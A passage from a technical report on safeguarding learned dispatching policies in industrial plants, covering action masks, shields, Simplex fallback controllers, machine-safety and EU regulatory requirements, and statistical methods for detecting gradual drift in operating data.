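1 − 0.998^44 ≈ 0.084

or about 8.4%. At 2,000 to 2,200 decisions an hour, this would produce roughly 170 to 185 false alarms every hour, and staff would soon ignore them.

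The fields on a real conveyor are not independent, since a busy hour raises many counts together. The share of flagged states lies between 0.2%, if all 44 fields leave their ranges at the same moments, and 44 × 0.2% = 8.8%, if no two ever do. A plant can measure the actual share by running the checks on its old logs.

If the values vary independently, each range would have to cover about 99.977% of normal values to flag only 1% of normal states. The Hitachi logs contain about two million decisions per incoming point, so roughly 230 records would lie beyond each limit. That is enough to set the limit, although neighbouring records are similar and so provide less information than their number suggests. The wider range also lets more faulty readings through.

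Another option is to raise an alarm only when at least two fields are out of range. With the original limits and independent fields, this would flag about 0.4% of normal states. But it would miss a single broken counter, which is one of the most common faults. A better rule for catching that fault would be to raise an alarm when the same field has been out of range for several decisions in a row.

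### Masking forbidden destinations

Good inputs don't guarantee a permitted output. A policy network usually gives each action a, here a destination, a score l_a, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. An action mask removes the forbidden actions first. If m_a is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the probability of choosing action a in state s is

π(a | s) = m_a exp(l_a) / Σ_b m_b exp(l_b)

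where the sum covers all actions b. The execution layer described earlier supplies the set of permitted actions. Here is an example with four storage points, two of which have full queues:

| Storage point | Pallets in queue | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (full) | 2.0 | 45.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 27.6% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 8 (full) | 1.0 | 16.7% | 0% |
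| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 10.2% | 26.9% |

The policy still prefers point 2 to point 4 by the same ratio, about 2.7 to 1.

A mask based on the current queue can be out of date by the time a pallet arrives. A full storage point may have room by then, and a point with three free places may already have six pallets on their way to it. Hitachi's Medium and High heuristics avoid this problem by excluding every storage point with more than a set number of incoming pallets. A learned policy could use the same filter as its mask.

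### When no action remains

Software often applies the mask by replacing each forbidden score with a large negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −100,000,000 as an example. This works as long as at least one action is allowed. If all four storage points are full, all four scores become the same number, and softmax gives each point a probability of 25%. The software would then pick a forbidden destination at random without reporting an error. If the mask used minus infinity instead, the calculation would become zero divided by zero.

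The software therefore has to count the permitted actions before it calls the policy. If there are none, the right response depends on the reason. Surplus pallets can circle on this conveyor, so the plant may decide to relax the rule against full queues temporarily, but it should not relax a quality hold. The system can also keep the load at the incoming point, but only until the next load arrives.

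Some systems include a null action, which does nothing. In *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of assembly lines, the null action replaces any infeasible action the network outputs. If the null action is always permitted, the list of permitted actions is never empty, but the policy can then leave a machine idle while work is waiting. A plant would therefore need to limit how many times in a row the policy may choose it.

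### Keeping the mask after training

A policy trained with a mask still needs it in operation. Huang and Ontañón trained policies to collect resources in a simple strategy game, with a mask that blocked most invalid choices. The policies scored 40 on every map size. Removing the mask after training lowered the score to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. Without it, the policy on the largest map chose an invalid unit to command about 150 times per game of at most 200 steps.

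This happens because a masked action has a probability of practically zero during training, so its score stays unchanged and the policy never learns to avoid it. Penalizing invalid actions through the reward instead worked well only on the smallest map. On the largest, policies trained this way scored at most 0.5, because almost every action they tried was invalid and they rarely found a reward. In a plant, a policy trained with a mask could start choosing invalid actions if a software update stopped the adapter from sending the mask. A test with a deliberately forbidden action would reveal this before the policy goes live.

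In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) apply masks to a simulated job shop with machine breakdowns and random arrivals. They model the shop as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens representing jobs and resources move from place to place when certain conditions hold. Each possible action has a guard, a function that returns 1 if the conditions are met and 0 if not. The guards provide the mask directly, so engineers don't have to write and maintain a separate list of rules.

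The team also tried to teach the policy the rules themselves. During training, they added a penalty proportional to the total probability of forbidden actions:

L_inv = λ Σ π(a | s), summed over all forbidden actions a

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes the probability of forbidden actions down but doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero. If the remaining probability were 0.1% and the policy sampled its actions, a system making 2,100 decisions an hour would still make about two forbidden choices an hour. The penalty may help training, but it can't replace the external mask. Lassoued and colleagues keep an external mask for breakdowns, because a breakdown is an outside event that the policy gains nothing from learning to imitate.

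Lassoued and colleagues report that their policy consistently beat the dispatching heuristics in simulation. The comparison is fair in one important respect, because the heuristics chose from the same filtered list of actions. The researchers also describe the method as fault-tolerant, since the policy always picks the next best feasible action however many machines are down. But the mask that filters the list ensures only that the action is feasible. Whether it is a good choice with half the machines down depends on training, and if every suitable machine is down, there is no feasible action to pick.

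Any error in the snapshot also carries over to the mask computed from it, which is one reason invalid dispatches remained in Hoss and Klarmann's simulation even with the execution layer.

### Limits on tuned parameters

When a policy tunes a parameter, as with the waiting threshold T at Applied Materials, there is no list of actions to mask. The usual protection is a range. Norman and colleagues scale the possible values so that the network's output lies between −1 and 1. A linear conversion from output y to threshold would be

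T = T_min + (T_max − T_min) × (y + 1) / 2

If the limits were 1 and 6 hours, an output of −1 would give 1 hour, 0 would give 3.5 hours and 1 would give 6 hours. As long as the software keeps y within its bounds, the policy can't set T outside the limits. But it can still keep T at a harmful value within them, or switch T between the two limits every half hour.

A second limit can restrict how far T moves at each update. With a maximum step of half an hour, the policy would need ten updates, or five hours, to go from one end of the range to the other. Staff would have time to notice a harmful trend, but the policy would also respond more slowly to a breakdown. Because a very low T does more harm than a very high one, it makes sense to allow larger steps up than down.

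The surrounding heuristic may also need to limit how often machines change settings. In the Applied Materials simulation, a dispatcher that changed a machine's energy setting every time the queue shifted would waste much of the machine's day. The heuristic changes the setting only if enough lots are waiting for the new one and not many still need the current one. It must also keep the number of machines on high energy within one of the target of three, so between two and four of the ten. These rules apply whatever value of T the policy chooses.

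### Shielding

A mask checks only whether an action is permitted now, but a permitted action can lead to a state from which the plant can no longer avoid trouble. A shield is a checker that also blocks actions that lead to such states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to RL and illustrated it with a water tank.

The tank holds up to 100 litres. With the valve open, water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second, and it flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. Once the valve has opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add six litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

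The same reasoning applies to a conveyor loop. Suppose a loop jams if it ever holds 120 pallets, and up to 15 more may already be on their way and can't be recalled. If no pallets leave in the meantime, sending one more when the loop holds 104 could bring the total to 120. A shield would block the new pallet at 104, while a mask based only on the current count would allow new pallets until the loop held 119.

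To build a shield, engineers need a safety rule in a formal language and a model of how the plant can respond to each action. The model can be coarse, but it has to include every response that could happen. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the plant always gives the worst response the model allows. The algorithm finds all states from which some sequence of decisions can avoid the forbidden states forever, and blocks every action that could take the plant out of this set.

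The game for the water tank has 602 states. A conveyor has far more, since 20 queues with zero to eight pallets each allow 9^20, or about 10^19, combinations. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the computation needed to build the shield depends on the safety rule and the coarse model, not on parts of the plant irrelevant to the rule. A shield against jams might therefore track only the number of pallets in each loop and on the way to it.

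The shield can sit before the policy and supply a list of safe actions, much like a mask. It can also sit after the policy and replace an unsafe choice, which suits a finished policy because it needs no retraining. If the policy ranks the destinations, the shield can choose the highest-ranked safe one. In both positions, the shield has to stay active after training.

As long as the plant matches the model, the policy never breaks the rule, and the shield always leaves at least one action available. This guarantee ends as soon as something happens in the plant that the model excludes, such as workers putting 20 extra pallets on the loop by hand. The algorithm counts such a case as a win, because the shield only has to work in plants that match the model. From then on, the shield may permit every action. A plant should therefore compare each observed change with the model and raise an alarm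 at the first mismatch.

Recent research tries to reduce the need for an exact model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers strict guarantees for plants with random behaviour, but only if the safety-relevant probabilities are known. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues note that these probabilities are seldom known in practice. They estimate them from samples and build a shield for the worst case consistent with the estimates. The shield is safe with high confidence, and it can block fewer useful actions when there are more samples. However, the estimates may no longer be accurate if the plant changes after sampling.

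*RECREG* (2026) describes several versions of one shielding method. The version that is given all of the plant's transition probabilities guarantees safety from the start of training. A version without a model learns to estimate how dangerous each action is and guarantees only that the estimate converges, so early decisions can be unsafe. For a live factory, that learning would have to happen in a simulator.

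A shield may also permit a small risk. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a policy to cross a slippery grid without falling into lava, using shields with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Both shields allowed a few falls. The unshielded policy also earned a reasonable reward in the end but kept falling throughout training, so a good reward was not evidence of safety. Anyone who applies such a threshold to dispatching has to establish whether it covers one decision or a whole run, because a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour can have an unsafe event every day even if the risk per decision is tiny.

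Dispatching research seems to have adopted masks much more readily than shields. *Correctness Learning* (2025), a job-scheduling paper, objects that shields only keep decisions on permitted paths and don't improve the result. It proposes using formal proofs to guide the learning itself. The objection is fair with regard to throughput, but shields are only meant to prevent forbidden states.

### The Simplex architecture

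While shielding corrects individual actions, the Simplex architecture takes control away from the learned policy when the plant gets too close to a safety boundary. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the design to about 20 years earlier. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the design was originally intended for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while it was running.

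In this architecture, the learned policy is the advanced controller and normally runs the plant. A simpler baseline controller can keep the plant safe, and a monitor switches control between the two. In the classical design, engineers verify the baseline controller and the monitor but not the advanced controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the boundary using recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the plant safe forever. The monitor has to switch to that controller before the plant leaves the set of recoverable states, so it adds a margin for how much the state can change between two checks.

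In the conveyor example, the baseline controller might stop sending pallets to the loop. Up to 15 could still arrive, so the plant can recover only if the loop holds no more than 104. If the loop can gain four pallets between checks, the monitor has to switch to the baseline controller when the count exceeds 100. It can return control to the policy once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

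The baseline controller doesn't have to do the same job as the policy. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. A controller that only empties the loop can't fill orders, but it is much easier to verify than a complete dispatcher.

Many plants would rather fall back on their old heuristic. This is sensible, but it provides the Simplex guarantee only if someone has proved that the heuristic avoids the forbidden states from every state in which it might take over. Years of good service under normal conditions don't prove this, because the monitor switches to the heuristic when conditions are bad.

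In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the baseline controller. Roughly, the monitor accepts a new action only if it can also confirm a safe backup plan from the resulting state. Otherwise, it carries out the last plan that passed. They prove that the method is safe and demonstrate it on groups of robots and simulated F-16 aircraft, including cases where the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. For a dispatcher, the monitor would need a model that can predict a plan's effects accurately enough, and time to make that prediction before each decision.

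Simplex is easier to apply where a single backup manoeuvre can avert the danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that prevents fighter jets from hitting the ground, using a predefined roll and pull as the backup. A plant has no single manoeuvre that resolves every jam or late order. Stopping all dispatches usually prevents further congestion, but it also stops production, and it can't rescue a lot that must reach its next step within an hour. Simplex is therefore better suited to enforcing a few physical limits in a plant than to protecting dispatching performance as a whole.

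### Machine safety functions

All the checks so far protect production. They can stop the policy from jamming a loop or running a blocked job, but a site should not rely on them to prevent a vehicle from hitting a worker. Emergency stops, obstacle detection, guards and speed limits near people have to work whatever the policy outputs, even when its server has crashed or an attacker controls it.

The policy may send a driverless truck down an aisle when the dispatching software doesn't know that someone is standing there. A scanner on the truck has to detect the person and stop the truck, and no dispatch command may override the stop. The dispatcher can receive notice of the stop and give the truck's next task to another vehicle, but it needs no way to release the stop.

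While a machine is in emergency stop, commands may collect in a queue. If the adapter sends them all when someone resets the button, the machine might start moving while a worker is still inside the guarded area. The plant should discard those commands, require a deliberate restart at the machine, and then run the policy again on a new snapshot.

Testing alone could hardly show that a learned policy is reliable enough to take over a safety function. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. At level 2, a function in continuous use must have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a plant would need about three million hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years on one system. Published tests of dispatching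 policies cover a tiny fraction of that time, mostly in simulation.

IEC 61508 also requires evidence that other software can't interfere with a safety function. Otherwise, that software has to meet the safety requirements too. If a dispatching policy ran on the same controller as the emergency stop, every retraining could affect the safety case. Keeping them on separate systems lets engineers update the policy without touching the safety functions.

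ISO 3691-4 applies to driverless industrial trucks and the systems they belong to, including mobile robots that carry pallets. Its 2023 edition sets requirements for functions such as braking and detecting people, and for the zones where the trucks operate. The safety assessment covers particular routes and conditions, so the dispatcher's action mask should exclude destinations outside the approved zones. The truck's own safety system still has to work if the mask fails.

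### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive from January 20, 2027, according to The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), as consolidated in May 2026, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A safety component is a physical or digital component, including software, that is designed or intended to fulfil a safety function, is sold independently, would endanger people if it failed, and is not needed for the machine to run.

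A policy that only chooses the next job or storage point is not a safety component under this definition, because it has no safety function. It would have one if a warehouse removed a barrier and relied on the policy to keep robots away from people, even if the developers intended the software only to raise throughput.

Installing a learned policy on existing equipment may also count as a "substantial modification", which can bring a manufacturer's legal duties. The definition covers digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee and that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Sending the same pallets to different storage points at the same speed would not normally meet this test, but sending trucks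 through a walkway might if the site then had to add protective devices and alter its safety controls.

Machine learning in safety functions faces stricter rules. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* page lists six categories of equipment that require assessment by a third party. Two of them cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures safety functions, either as a separate component or embedded in a machine. Neither applies to a dispatcher outside the safety functions. The regulation's list of definitions does not define "self-evolving", so it doesn't settle whether the term covers a model that stays fixed after training.

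In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of an annex to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Eurogip, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI therefore no longer apply directly to machinery. In principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

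In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change because the European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the machinery rules. They give the example of a warehouse forklift whose AI system fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They also warn that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove such braking systems from the high-risk category. The gap has little direct effect on a policy that only assigns tasks to forklifts. But a site that relies on AI braking to make those tasks safe can't assume that the AI Act's requirements cover the braking system, and should ask the supplier for evidence of how the system performs and what it records.

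## Detecting gradual drift in operating data

If wear on the Hitachi conveyor added a tenth of a second every week to the 10 seconds a storage point needs per pallet, every snapshot could still pass all the input checks. Only a comparison across many hours or weeks would reveal the change. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes drift detection as checking whether live behaviour is still consistent with previously validated operation. Drift detection applies to the data stream as a whole and doesn't show whether any single decision was good.

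### What to track

No single quantity reveals every kind of drift, so a plant needs to track several.

| Quantity | Example on the conveyor | Change it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hourly distribution of each of the 44 fields | New product mix, seasonal demand | Many changes do no harm |
| Mix of actions | Share of loads sent to each storage point | A policy that reacts to new conditions or a faulty update | A new mix may be better or worse |
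| Prediction errors | Actual minus expected travel time of each pallet | Worn machines, altered routes | Someone has to build and maintain the forecast |
| Results | Throughput, lateness | Anything that hurts output | They arrive late and depend on demand |

The plant also has to choose a baseline for recent operating data. Comparing the data with the training data shows whether the policy is still running under the conditions it learned from, while comparing them with the first weeks of live operation shows whether anything has changed since release. The two baselines can differ from the first day because the policy's own decisions can change conditions in the plant (policy-induced shift).

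### Comparing two periods

For one variable, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The software divides the values into categories and calculates

PSI = Σ (a_i − e_i) × ln(a_i / e_i)

where e_i is the share of reference records in category i and a_i is the share of live records. The index is zero if the shares are identical, and many companies raise an alarm at 0.2. Suppose the loads sent to the three conveyor loops shift as follows:

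| | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Week 10 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.06 |
| Week 20 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.24 |

By week 10, loop 3 receives half as many loads again as before, but the index is still far below 0.2.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no categories. It uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max_x |F_ref(x) − F_live(x)|

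F(x) is the share of values at or below x. With n live records and a much larger reference, a gap above about 1.63/√n is significant at the 1% level. The limit is 0.16 for 100 records but only 0.007 for the roughly 50,000 decisions the conveyor makes in a day, so a day's data would trigger an alarm over a difference of less than one percentage point. Because PSI can miss a shift that matters and the KS test can flag an unimportant one, a sensible rule would require a gap that is both significant and large enough to affect dispatching.

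PSI has the opposite problem with small samples, which cause false alarms. With ten categories and no change in the data, it averages roughly 9/n for n records, or 0.18 for 50, already close to the alarm threshold. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured the effect over 30 simulated days without drift, drawing each day's batch at random from a public income data set with 14 fields. PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on fewer than two with 200.

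The KS test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 at every batch size. That rate is suspiciously low, because testing even one field a day at Singh's 5% level should give 1.5 false alarms in 30 days on average. The software may have tested fewer fields than intended or been stricter than the nominal 5%.

Tests on single fields can't detect a change in how fields combine. Suppose two loops used to be busy at the same times and quiet at the same times, and after a change of routing one is busy whenever the other is quiet. Each loop is still busy half the time, so PSI and D are both zero. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead:

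MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are reference records, y and y′ are live records, and k measures similarity. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. If the two periods have the same distribution, records are as similar across periods as within them, and the result is zero.

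With quiet coded as 0, busy as 1 and σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.684 within each period and 0.607 between periods. MMD² is therefore 2 × 0.684 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.15. The software then shuffles the records between the two periods many times, recalculating MMD² each time, to test whether such a value could be due to chance.

Tests on single fields are still needed alongside MMD. When Singh shifted only the age field, even by 20 years, MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, while the KS test raised alarms on up to 90% of the drift days. A change in one field adds little to a distance calculated over all 14 fields.

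### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 1% level raises a false alarm in one of every hundred healthy comparisons. If the plant tests 44 fields every hour, the expected number of false alarms is

44 × 24 × 0.01 ≈ 10.6 per day

As with the range checks on single snapshots, correlation between fields makes the alarms cluster, but it doesn't change their average number.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. To average at most one false alarm per 100 days, each of the 1,056 daily tests needs a significance level of about 0.001%. For a normally distributed average, the deviation needed for an alarm rises from 2.6 to 4.4 standard errors, so small drifts take longer to detect. Singh concludes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so that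 experiment doesn't support the claim.

The daily cycle is one of two features of plant data that push the true number well above 10.6. If the reference covers whole days, the morning rush differs from it every morning, and dozens of fields may trigger alarms at once. Comparing Monday's early shift with earlier Monday early shifts removes this effect, and comparing December with the previous December does the same for a seasonal peak. But matching periods this way leaves much less reference data. A site may have only one or two Decembers on record, and its layout may have changed since.

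The other feature is correlation between successive records, which remains after matching by shift. Two snapshots taken seven seconds apart are nearly identical. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and decays geometrically with distance, 500 snapshots estimate an average about as precisely as 26 independent ones would (500 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9)). A KS test that assumes 500 independent snapshots would use a limit of 0.07, whereas a limit based on 26 would be 0.32.

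*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds on shuffled records and then ran the detectors on two data sets in their original order. The detectors raised an alarm in 68% to 99% of the runs that did not contain the change they were meant to find. Correlation between records caused part of this, and other drift in the data also contributed. Setting the thresholds on records in their original order removed the false alarms, but left the detectors with almost no power to find the change.

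*End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) argues that fixed thresholds suit industrial data badly because the data fluctuate so much. Its system learns how much the data normally change between time windows and flags unusually large changes. A plant could apply this to the differences between one Monday and the next. Slow wear could look like a normal change every week, though, so the plant should also compare the data with a fixed reference.

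### A CUSUM on hourly throughput

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart suits slow wear because it adds up small deviations that would be unremarkable on their own. To detect falls in throughput, it calculates

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + (μ − x_i)/σ − k)

where x_i is the throughput in hour i, μ and σ are its normal mean and standard deviation, and S_0 is zero. The allowance k keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best k is half the shift that the plant wants to detect. No other chart with the same average time between false alarms detects a shift of that size sooner on average.

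For example, the conveyor under Hitachi's High heuristic had a median simulated throughput of 4,552 pallets an hour, and Lee and colleagues report quartiles of 4,505 and 4,589. If throughput is normally distributed, the gap of 84 between the quartiles implies a standard deviation of 84/1.349, or about 62. With a mean of 4,550, k = 0.5 and h = 5, the allowance is 31 pallets and the alarm threshold is 310. Each hour, the chart adds 4,519 minus the actual throughput to a running total, which never goes below zero.

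In this invented sequence, the underlying mean falls by one standard deviation, to 4,488, after hour 3:

| Hour | Throughput | Added | Sum in pallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4581 | −62 | 0 |
| 2 | 4502 | 17 | 17 |
| 3 | 4566 | −47 | 0 |
| 4 | 4470 | 49 | 49 |
| 5 | 4525 | −6 | 43 |
| 6 | 4431 | 88 | 131 |
| 7 | 4502 | 17 | 148 |
| 8 | 4448 | 71 | 219 |
| 9 | 4533 | −14 | 205 |
| 10 | 4461 | 58 | 263 |
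| 11 | 4490 | 29 | 292 |
| 12 | 4476 | 43 | 335 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the ninth hour after the drop. An ordinary control chart, which raises an alarm when a single value is more than three standard deviations from the mean, would not have raised one, because no hourly value is below 4,364.

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, reports that a chart with these settings that checks for both rises and falls takes an average of 10.4 readings to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 43.9 for the ordinary chart. In a healthy process, the chart with these settings raises a false alarm every 465 readings on average, or about every 19 days here. Checking only for falls would roughly halve the number of false alarms, but rises are worth detecting too because one may mean that a scanner has started counting pallets twice.

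SAS, a maker of statistical software, calls the expected number of readings before an alarm the average run length. It should be long when the process is healthy and short after a shift, and h sets the trade-off:

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fall of 62 pallets an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 hours (7 days) | 8.4 hours |
| 5 | 465 hours (19 days) | 10.4 hours |
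| 6 | 1,277 hours (53 days) | 12.4 hours |

Raising h from 5 to 6 seems worthwhile for this plant. It delays detection by two hours, during which the conveyor would lose about 124 pallets, but it nearly triples the time between false alarms. Smaller falls take much longer to detect, with a fall of half a standard deviation taking 38 hours on average at h = 5.

After a repair or a policy update, the plant can start the sum at h/2 instead of zero to detect any remaining problem sooner. With h = 5, this reduces the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 6.35 readings, but false alarms come every 430 readings on average instead of every 465.

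These figures are based on the assumptions that the readings are independent and normally distributed and that μ and σ are known. The figure of 62 comes from separate simulated hours, so it leaves out differences between day and night and problems that last from one hour to the next. On a real conveyor, engineers would first subtract the normal throughput for the same shift and then estimate the variation from their own logs. They should also run the chart on data from several healthy months to count its false alarms.

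### Adaptive windows

A CUSUM needs a known normal level. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, learns the level from the stream. It keeps a window of recent values, tries many ways of cutting it into an older and a newer part, and compares the two averages. For values between 0 and 1, such as whether each job was late, the original version declares a change when the averages differ by at least

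ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

where n_0 and n_1 are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total and δ sets the tolerance for false alarms. After a change, ADWIN drops the older records. Otherwise, the window keeps growing.

With δ = 0.002 and a window split into two halves of 500 jobs each, the share of late jobs has to differ by 17 percentage points between the halves before ADWIN detects a change. With 5,000 jobs in each half, a difference of about 6 points is enough. Software usually applies a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance. In either case, a long stable period lets ADWIN detect smaller changes, and a sudden large change still shows up within a short window.

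Because ADWIN drops the old records, a worse level of performance becomes the baseline for later comparisons, and staff who miss the first alarm may not get a second. A plant that uses ADWIN should therefore also compare performance with a fixed target.

### Conformal test martingales

A CUSUM is set by its average run length between false alarms, so even a healthy plant will eventually set one off. A conformal test martingale instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the martingale in *WATCH* as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

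The software first gives each record a strangeness score, such as the error in a pallet's predicted travel time. It then calculates the share of scores so far that are higher than the newest one:

p_t = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / total number of scores

The total includes the newest score, and u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If nothing has changed, the newest score is equally likely to take any rank, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors are growing, small values of p become more common.

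A simple bet on small values starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − p after each record. A p of 0.05 raises the stake by 45%, and a p of 0.95 reduces it by 45%. If p is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so the stake is not expected to grow. The probability that it ever reaches c times its starting value is then at most 1/c. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes, an alarm threshold of 100 means at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm on that stream, however often the software checks it. If 44 fields each had their own martingale, thresholds of 4,400 would keep the chance of any false alarm across all of them at or below 1%.

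This guarantee can make detection slow. Suppose drift confines p to values between 0 and 0.5. Starting from 1, the stake typically reaches 100 after about 22 records. But without drift, repeated bets usually lose money, and after 1,000 such records the stake would typically be around 10⁻²⁰. If drift began then, the stake would take about 230 records to reach 100. Practical versions keep some money in reserve, which reduces this delay.

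Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the detection delay of standard conformal martingales can grow in proportion to the length of the healthy period. They instead start a new bet at every record and combine the results with weights that preserve the limit on false alarms. In one simulation, this detected the changes that occurred latest about 350 times sooner. A plant that expects years of normal operation before drift would need a restarted version.

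Their proofs assume independent records, but successive snapshots of a conveyor depend on each other. Reusing one fixed reference set is also a problem, and *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does not claim the theoretical guarantee for that set-up. It instead checks false alarms on streams without drift. A dispatching team would have to run the same check on its own logs, and could make neighbouring records less dependent on each other by using one error per hour instead of one per pallet.

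### How detectors performed in recent tests

Most published tests of drift detection use detectors that monitor the errors of a classifier, a model that sorts records into categories. None of the recent comparisons below involves a dispatching policy.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real data sets with artificial changes inserted. It covered four kinds of change, both abrupt and gradual, with 50 trials for each combination of data set and kind of change. SEED and STEPD, which compare recent errors with older ones, performed most consistently. ADWIN's average rank was between 4 and 8 for abrupt changes and between 6 and 11 for gradual ones. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes, so they may have trouble detecting wear.

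The results are probably better than a plant would get. Cerqueira and colleagues shuffled the records to remove any existing drift, which also removed daily cycles and the correlation between successive records. They assumed, too, that the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction.

*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors with default settings on 16 data streams and found that none was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the largest share of changes and was among the fastest, but it was also among the more prone to false alarms. Page–Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, raised few false alarms but reacted slowly.

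Iovine and colleagues also showed that a detector's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the model whose errors it monitors. On one artificial stream, the detector DDM averaged about 238,000 records between false alarms with one classifier and about 1,400 with another. A false-alarm rate from a published benchmark is therefore of little use for setting alarms in a plant.

### Harmful and harmless drift

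If a warehouse starts selling more of a product that the policy already handles well, the inputs drift but the decisions remain good. Retraining in response to a drift alarm would then waste effort and could replace the policy with a worse one. Machine wear, by contrast, can hurt results while the inputs look normal.

Oda (2026), in *What Changed*, measured how much this distinction matters for classifiers on artificial streams of 20,000 records, with ten runs for each kind of change. When the rule connecting inputs to answers changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% on one type of stream. When only the inputs changed, retraining used 2,000 labelled records but raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every change in the rule. Detectors based on errors detected such changes more often, but they also raised alarms when only the inputs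 had changed.

Oda's own method estimates both kinds of change separately and had no false alarms or misses in these tests. It also has a third result for live data that barely overlap with the reference. Nobody can then tell from the data whether the old rule still holds, so the sensible response is to collect more. For a dispatcher, this third case is the dangerous form of input drift, because a surge of orders unlike anything in training may do harm even if doubling the share of a familiar product does not.

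Prinster and colleagues separate the cases with two martingales. One monitors only the inputs, and the other prediction errors after adjusting for mild changes in the inputs. On medical spending data with a harmless shift, the adjusted martingale avoided the unnecessary alarms that a standard one raised. On three data sets where the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, the adjusted martingale took an average of 116 to 190 records to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked the model's failures directly.

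*Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams* (Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 records from a simulator of a steel rolling mill, built from measurements at a real plant. The records covered one main product, three rarer ones and a bearing failure. Four standard anomaly detectors trained on the main product tended to flag the rarer products as well as the failure.

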